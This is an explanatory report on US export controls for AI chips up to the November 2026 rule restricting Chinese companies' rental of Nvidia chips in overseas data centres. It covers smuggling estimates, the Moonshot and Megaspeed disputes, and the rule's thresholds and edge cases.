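# US chip curbs and the move of Chinese AI labs to Huawei Ascend, November 2026

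## AI chips, export controls and the companies involved

In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres outside China. This extended its export controls, which bar sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users without a licence. By the end of the month reporters were describing pressure on China's AI developers and a faster move to Chinese processors, above all the Ascend line from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, named Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as labs whose progress could slow. It cited experts who expected chips to be scarcer in the short term and Beijing to have a stronger incentive to develop its own. The clearest support for the claim about Ascend comes from research by Orient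 Securities, a Chinese brokerage, summarised on 1 December in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. According to the brokerage, leading Chinese developers of language models had indicated that they would speed up their adoption of chips from Huawei and from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. The summary does not name the developers, so linking Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI to Ascend requires evidence about each lab.

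### The companies

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips on which most developers train their models, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. The relevant chips are the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2022, the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and the later Blackwell generation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put the share at 55% for 2025. The "Nvidia scandal" in the Agence France-Presse story concerns Huang personally. PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026) refers to reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had left as chief executive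 by 16 November, and Nvidia reinstated him a week later.

Huawei, the Shenzhen company that designs the Ascend chips, has been under US sanctions of its own since 2019. It relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make the chips. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Ascend has become China's leading alternative to Nvidia and that Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Huawei has also worked with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies to adapt their models to its chips.

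The three labs are best known for open-weight large language models, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. All three are close behind the leading American labs. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about three to six months, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

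Start-ups like these are more exposed to a shortage than Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, which invested early in data centres inside China. An equity strategist at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot would have to rent capacity from its rivals, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

### Inside an AI chip

People in the industry use "chip" loosely, for a single piece of silicon (a die) or for the finished device, which holds several dies in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing power, describes two core components, the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data that the logic die works on. HBM is a stack of memory dies, placed right beside the logic die because distance slows data transfer. Both components rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon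 containing thousands of tiny copper connections.

Manufacturers can make a single logic die no larger than about 850 square millimetres. Designers who want more computing power therefore put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

The other way to get more from a given area is to pack the transistors more tightly. This density depends on the factory's process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. The names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor, but a smaller number still means a denser chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A company stuck on an older node can compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so more of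 the factory's output is scrapped.

A government can limit another country's access to AI chips by withholding finished chips, the memory they use, or the machines that print dense transistors, and the United States has done all three.

### Training, inference and what they ask of a chip

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text from trillions of words or word pieces (tokens). A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the percentage of that speed that goes into useful work on the model. At 40%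 utilisation, ten thousand H100s need about 18 days for the run, and at 20% they need 35 days.

Post-training covers the stages that shape a model after pre-training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

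Inference means running a trained model to answer users, and it has two stages that load the hardware very differently. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must reread the model's weights from memory, along with the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far (the KV cache).

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory can deliver about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To keep the logic die busy, the chip must perform roughly 590 operations on each byte that arrives. When it decodes for a single user, it uses each one-byte weight for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights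 once for all of them. At about 300 users, the arithmetic and the memory reads would take equal time, but in practice the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user.

Pre-training and prefill avoid this problem because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight it fetches for all of them, so speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In pre-training, however, tens of thousands of chips must also keep exchanging results and wait for one another while they do. Reinforcement learning falls in between because the model has to generate all its attempts, which is decode work, before the training step can use them.

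The difference between training frontier models and providing AI services is important for a country with weaker chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who see room for affordable AI services in China even as frontier training faces challenges. Orient Securities also called training the major challenge, since individual Chinese chips still lag Nvidia's in computing performance.

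### Measuring computing power

US regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the chip does half as many operations, but each counts twice as much, so the result is the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot move a chip across a legal threshold just by quoting its speed in a different number format.

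Analysts also use TPP to add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's TPP by that of the H100, multiplies by the number of chips, and states the result in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down model for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370, so nearly seven of them make one H100-equivalent. But the H20 can be the better chip for decode because its memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 trillion bytes a second, and the H100-equivalent count doesn't include memory speed.

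The count also assumes that every chip performs as well in use as its specifications suggest. Much of the difference is due to software. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, which has been in development for nearly two decades, and Ascend chips with Huawei's counterpart, CANN. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature and expects Ascend's performance in use to fall below its H100-equivalent figure. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them closely enough to work as one machine, and sells these groups under the name SuperPoD.

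### US chip controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. In October 2022 it barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. The original test for chips combined computing power with the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. The new rules controlled any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and a second test, based on TPP relative to die area, covered some smaller chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

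In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that covered all HBM then in production. This affected Chinese chip designers more directly than the earlier limits on finished chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea had been supplying memory that Chinese factories could not yet make in quantity.

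The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was meant to control sales of advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies could buy freely, countries under a US arms embargo (including China) could not buy at all, and most other countries faced national caps. The standard cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which ended the caps on countries such as Malaysia.

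In December 2025 President Trump loosened the curbs on China itself by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. White House officials saw such sales as a way to slow the advance of Huawei and other Chinese companies, Semafor reported. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the greater risk was adding to China's AI computing power, because three million H200s in 2026 would give it more than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

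BIS put the decision into law with a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence for every sale, but officials would now decide applications case by case instead of presuming denial. This applied to chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Blackwell chips exceed both.

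The conditions required an exporter to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, though it could use samples. The chips could not go to military users, and the exporter had to show how the buyer would screen customers and guard the site. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, BIS also wanted a list of the intended remote users from China and several other countries.

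Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese labs by this route. Beijing had already begun steering companies towards domestic chips when Trump agreed to the sales. Kok and colleagues report that it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia later stopped the shipments, although it held some licences.

The January rule eased only exports from the United States to users located in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere else. A Chinese lab was therefore unlikely to be able to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them. A data-centre company from another country could buy the chips and sell time on them to Chinese customers, and until November 2026 BIS did not generally require a licence for that.

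## How Chinese labs obtained Nvidia computing power before November 2026

Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, bought chips that US rules allowed into China, and used chips that smugglers had brought in. News reports often conflate these three ways of obtaining computing power. Only the smuggling plainly broke US law, although the White House also accused Moonshot AI of breaking the export rules, partly by using chips in Thailand.

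### Permitted purchases

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, the chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Washington eased the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then limited imports itself. Epoch AI does not break down the national total by buyer.

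The H200 could have made this route much larger. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, or about a million H100-equivalents. But hardly any arrived, and Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported that Nvidia's first shipments under the new terms were small and came only around September. The US government was to take 25% of the sales. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites American conditions that complicated approvals, in addition to Beijing's reluctance.

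### Smuggled chips

Moving a controlled chip into China without a licence breaks US export law, but selling it there is legal under Chinese law, so resellers have been able to work fairly openly.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and three times what the country gained from the H20. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

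The range is wide because Epoch AI had to guess at quantities nobody has observed. It made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, discounted them for false reports and chips that never reached China, and scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. Its median guess was that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the second, it multiplied the number of resellers in China by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass them. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

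The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. The larger involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants have not been convicted, and the indictment identifies only about $510 million worth of servers as having reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

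Other estimates are of similar size, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that number to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI drew on the same work for its count of resellers. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show which chips were in the servers or who received them.

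In the best-known allegation against a lab, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. A purchase by a Chinese university with deep military ties is better documented. Procurement records show that the university bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

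Nvidia has since changed its position on smuggling in general. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

### Rented chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. If a data-centre company in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a lab in Beijing, the chips never enter China. The lab's engineers log in remotely, upload their code and training data, and copy out the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

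US law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips overseas, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not put the chips to a prohibited use. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told Agence France-Presse that the controls restricted "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", in the version that China Money Network published. Many people in Washington regarded this as a gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of restricted technology, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. By August BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

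There seems to be no public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rentals, and BIS gave no number when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The government may not have an estimate either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

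Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers including Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the Financial Times reported. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips in Indonesia under these deals, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays the newspaper's report. If each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, roughly the rate Epoch AI uses for an earlier Blackwell chip, the 6,000 chips equal about 15,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could finish a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

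Moonshot AI had a smaller deal, worth $150 million, for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In early November it was also looking for capacity at data centres in Europe, as Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported. (A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI chips.)

Renting probably mattered most for training frontier models because the other two routes were poorly suited to it. The chips that China could legally import in quantity were slow at the arithmetic that pre-training depends on. Smuggled Blackwells were fast enough, but a large run needs thousands of matching chips in one building, connected by fast links. Some smuggling cases reached that scale, but many of the resellers journalists found in 2024 dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. A data centre outside China could order a complete cluster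 from Nvidia's suppliers and have it installed and serviced as normal. Distance also matters less in training than in inference, since no user is waiting for an answer.

This is an inference from what each route could supply, and nobody has published figures on what the rented chips were used for. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Agence France-Presse that Chinese developers still trained their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, which could be smuggled or rented. Labs rented chips for inference as well as training. In Europe, Moonshot was mainly interested in inference capacity, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

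### The dispute over Moonshot's chips

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of violating US export rules to build its Kimi K3 model. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers containing GB300s and also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

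The legal basis for these two charges differs. US rules barred the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and an official memo reaffirmed the ban in May. If Moonshot bought the servers, the sale was illegal wherever they were located. Using someone else's chips in Thailand was generally allowed, so whether Moonshot's use was legal depends on who owned the chips and on what terms it used them. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) described the government's case as covering both purchased systems and time rented on foreign clouds. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and Huang disagreed with the accusation, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

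US officials had also been examining whether companies had exploited a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. Chips shipped this way stay outside China, as rented chips do, but a Chinese company controls the hardware.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators asked for the sales records. In a statement quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), an Nvidia spokesperson said the US government had not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist or formally told Nvidia that it needed a licence to supply the company.

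Megaspeed became widely known after Jensen Huang publicly admitted on 8 November 2026 to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that the affair was with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and that American officials had concluded that Chinese intelligence was using her as an asset. Reuters could not confirm the spying claim. China's foreign ministry called the claims "purely unsubstantiated", and its spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for technology blockades. US officials had offered no public evidence by 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*).

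Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after input from senior US officials left it confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence operation targeted him.

In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, Huang denied giving Alice Huang any sensitive information and wrote that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. House Republicans said that in a closed interview on 1 December he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off, but two days later he told senators that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't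 know" 122 times during the House interview, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

Some of Alice Huang's business links to Chinese technology companies are better documented than the spying claim. Company filings in Singapore show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huang had business dealings and investment ties with Alibaba and Tencent. None of this shows that Alibaba or Tencent received smuggled chips.

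### The rush for rented capacity

Chinese companies expected the scandal to lead to tighter controls. On 12 November Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad while they still could. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve overseas chips, and some companies had contacted data-centre operators to reserve them. Smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared most that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate.

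Capacity was already getting harder to find. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had begun to limit how much its partners could rent to Chinese customers, with a 51% quota for customers from outside China. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million. Grey-market traders in China were also stockpiling chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling.

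BIS restricted remote access before the Senate had voted. Its rule took effect on 19 November, a week after the Reuters report. Moonshot abandoned its $150 million Indonesian deal the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

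## The November 2026 rule on renting American AI chips abroad

BIS filed its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), for public inspection on 16 November 2026, during the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to send such chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

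An interim final rule binds companies from the start, while the public can still comment on it. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will accept comments through 19 January 2027 and may then revise the rule.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." But work on the rule had begun before Huang resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a measure that was already close to completion and could help the Commerce Department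 answer its critics.

### The licence requirement for data centres

The central provision, a new § 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to a company that exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The company needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Its more than 20 members include China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea.

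In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the rule, BIS therefore expects data centres, chip exporters and foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

The supplier, not the Chinese lab, has to apply for the licence, and BIS will decide case by case. As written, case-by-case review is less strict than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to buy chips for their own data centres abroad.

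Under the rule, BIS controls the delivery of a chip to a data centre that will rent it out. An engineer in Beijing who logs in to the chip is still not exporting anything. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the semiconductor research firm of that name, describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it.

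The rule applies to the hardware, so it can cover a Malaysian company that rents out chips made in Taiwan. The American "foreign direct product" rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and BIS has kept its worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also restricted the *de minimis* exemption, which normally frees a foreign-made product from US control if controlled American parts account for only a small share of its value. A server maker cannot use the exemption for a covered American chip if it knows that the server is going to a data centre that needs a licence under § 744.24.

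The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which BIS has controlled under other provisions since 2024.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the models that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network shows its users. BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat as advanced general models. The exemption helps companies that run large shops or social networks most, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and does little for Moonshot AI or Z.ai. It is also difficult to police, because the same cluster can train a recommender or a language model, and the data-centre operator may not see which.

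### The threshold in practice

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation for a data centre that uses only H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit, and the 758th takes it over.

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A chip's legal TPP is the highest figure across its number formats, and Nvidia has made its chips much faster at 4-bit operations. By Nvidia's specifications, each GB300 chip does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. At that rate, 200 chips reach the threshold. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so it takes three racks to exceed it. Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia come to about 30 times the threshold.

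At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s would need about 230 days for a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 18 days for ten thousand H100s. That is too slow for competitive pre-training of large models, but 757 chips would be enough for experiments, fine-tuning and small models.

Inference is less constrained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so 757 of them could run 47 copies. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from both training and running advanced models on these chips, but a lab could still serve a modest number of users from one site without anyone needing a licence.

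The threshold applies to the computing power provided to covered companies, not the site's total capacity. A site with 50,000 chips stays below it if it rents only 500 H100s to a Chinese customer. If it rents 500 each to two unrelated Chinese customers, it may exceed the threshold, depending on whether BIS adds them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would count all of its Chinese customers as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

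### Hard cases

Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Norway. The Norwegian operator's supplier needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement, because the ultimate parent is in China, even though the contract, invoices and staff are all in Singapore. A supplier selling the chips to the subsidiary would have needed a licence even before November. BIS had confirmed earlier in the year that this requirement covers Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere outside the United States, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

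A start-up that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, with no parent company left in China, is harder to classify. If its headquarters really are in Singapore, it appears to fall outside the definition. But the supplier still has to look into Chinese ownership and control, and a token head office there would be an obvious warning sign.

Splitting the hardware between buildings does not necessarily keep it under the limit. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to a Chinese lab provide about 6.3 million TPP apiece, well under the limit, but 12.7 million together. The rule adds them up if they are "linked data centres", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Two sites that an operator uses for a single training job would almost certainly meet that definition. Sites that belong to unrelated companies and run separate services probably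 would not, even if the tenant is the same.

A lab might be able to get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten independent providers, for a total of 7,000. It could not easily pre-train a large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances, but it could use them to answer users or to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It is uncertain whether BIS would regard the sites as linked because the customer's own software coordinates them.

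Chips already installed abroad can also require a licence if their use changes, even if they don't move. For example, an operator in Malaysia may have bought chips to serve local banks and later decided to rent them to a Chinese lab. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, is responsible for getting any required licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

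Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions". BIS is therefore threatening their supply of new chips, not declaring the existing service illegal on day 91. The grace period does not cover new services. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect until 21 December 2026 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

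### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning chips may end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

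Section 744.24 depends on what the supplier knows, which is a weakness because a dishonest buyer in Malaysia can say that its customers are Malaysian. The licence requirement for the whole country addresses this by letting BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a British company such as Nscale needs one for a similar site in Indonesia. The exemption does not cover § 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence under that section if its chips are to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

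For a Chinese lab renting many chips, it makes little legal difference whether the data centre is in one of the five listed countries. Moonshot looked for capacity in Europe, which is not on the list, but a European operator that wants to rent more than 757 H100s to Moonshot comes under the same data-centre provision as a Thai one. In the five countries, though, even a company with no Chinese customers must apply, unless it is American.

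The rule also restores older licence requirements for chips going to countries that BIS considers national security or missile technology risks, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced these with a worldwide requirement.

### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS had already tried to prevent this in January 2025 with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under that rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. The manufacturer sees the design but may not know who will use the chip or for what.

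One way to overcome the presumption was to deal with a designer that BIS had approved or otherwise authorised. Another, described in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, was for packaged chips with no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. These limits allow many phone and laptop chips but exclude large AI processors such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

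The November rule removes some of these routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The routes that remain depend on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The change affects designers in places for which AI chips need a licence, which now include the five newly listed countries. BIS wants more oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer with an office in Singapore to present an order as an ordinary local one.

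The formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule changes less, since the Trump administration had already promised not to enforce it. Besides the national caps, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS has removed those controls and several exceptions for chip exports, but kept an exception that helps companies make and develop advanced chips.

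The repeal settles a legal uncertainty. Parts of the Diffusion Rule restated older restrictions, and companies had been unsure whether the promise not to enforce the rule also covered those parts. BIS said the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force.

### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls". It also asserts that some earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access already needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about those projects "significant but contestable".

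A reasonable argument supports BIS's position in some cases. Exporters already needed a licence for advanced chips destined for a Chinese-headquartered company, wherever it was located. A Chinese lab might choose the servers, commit to paying for them over their whole working life and be the only tenant, while a Thai company legally owns them. A prosecutor could then argue that the chips were destined for the lab from the start and that the rental contract disguised a sale.

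The argument is much weaker for ordinary cloud services. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that US controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. In August 2026 Stanciuc still described the rentals as legal. The House of Representatives would also have had little need to pass the Remote Access Security Act if existing law already covered remote use.

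The 90-day period also fits badly with a broad reading of the old law. It would be odd to invite operators to apply for permission to continue a service if every such service had been a violation.

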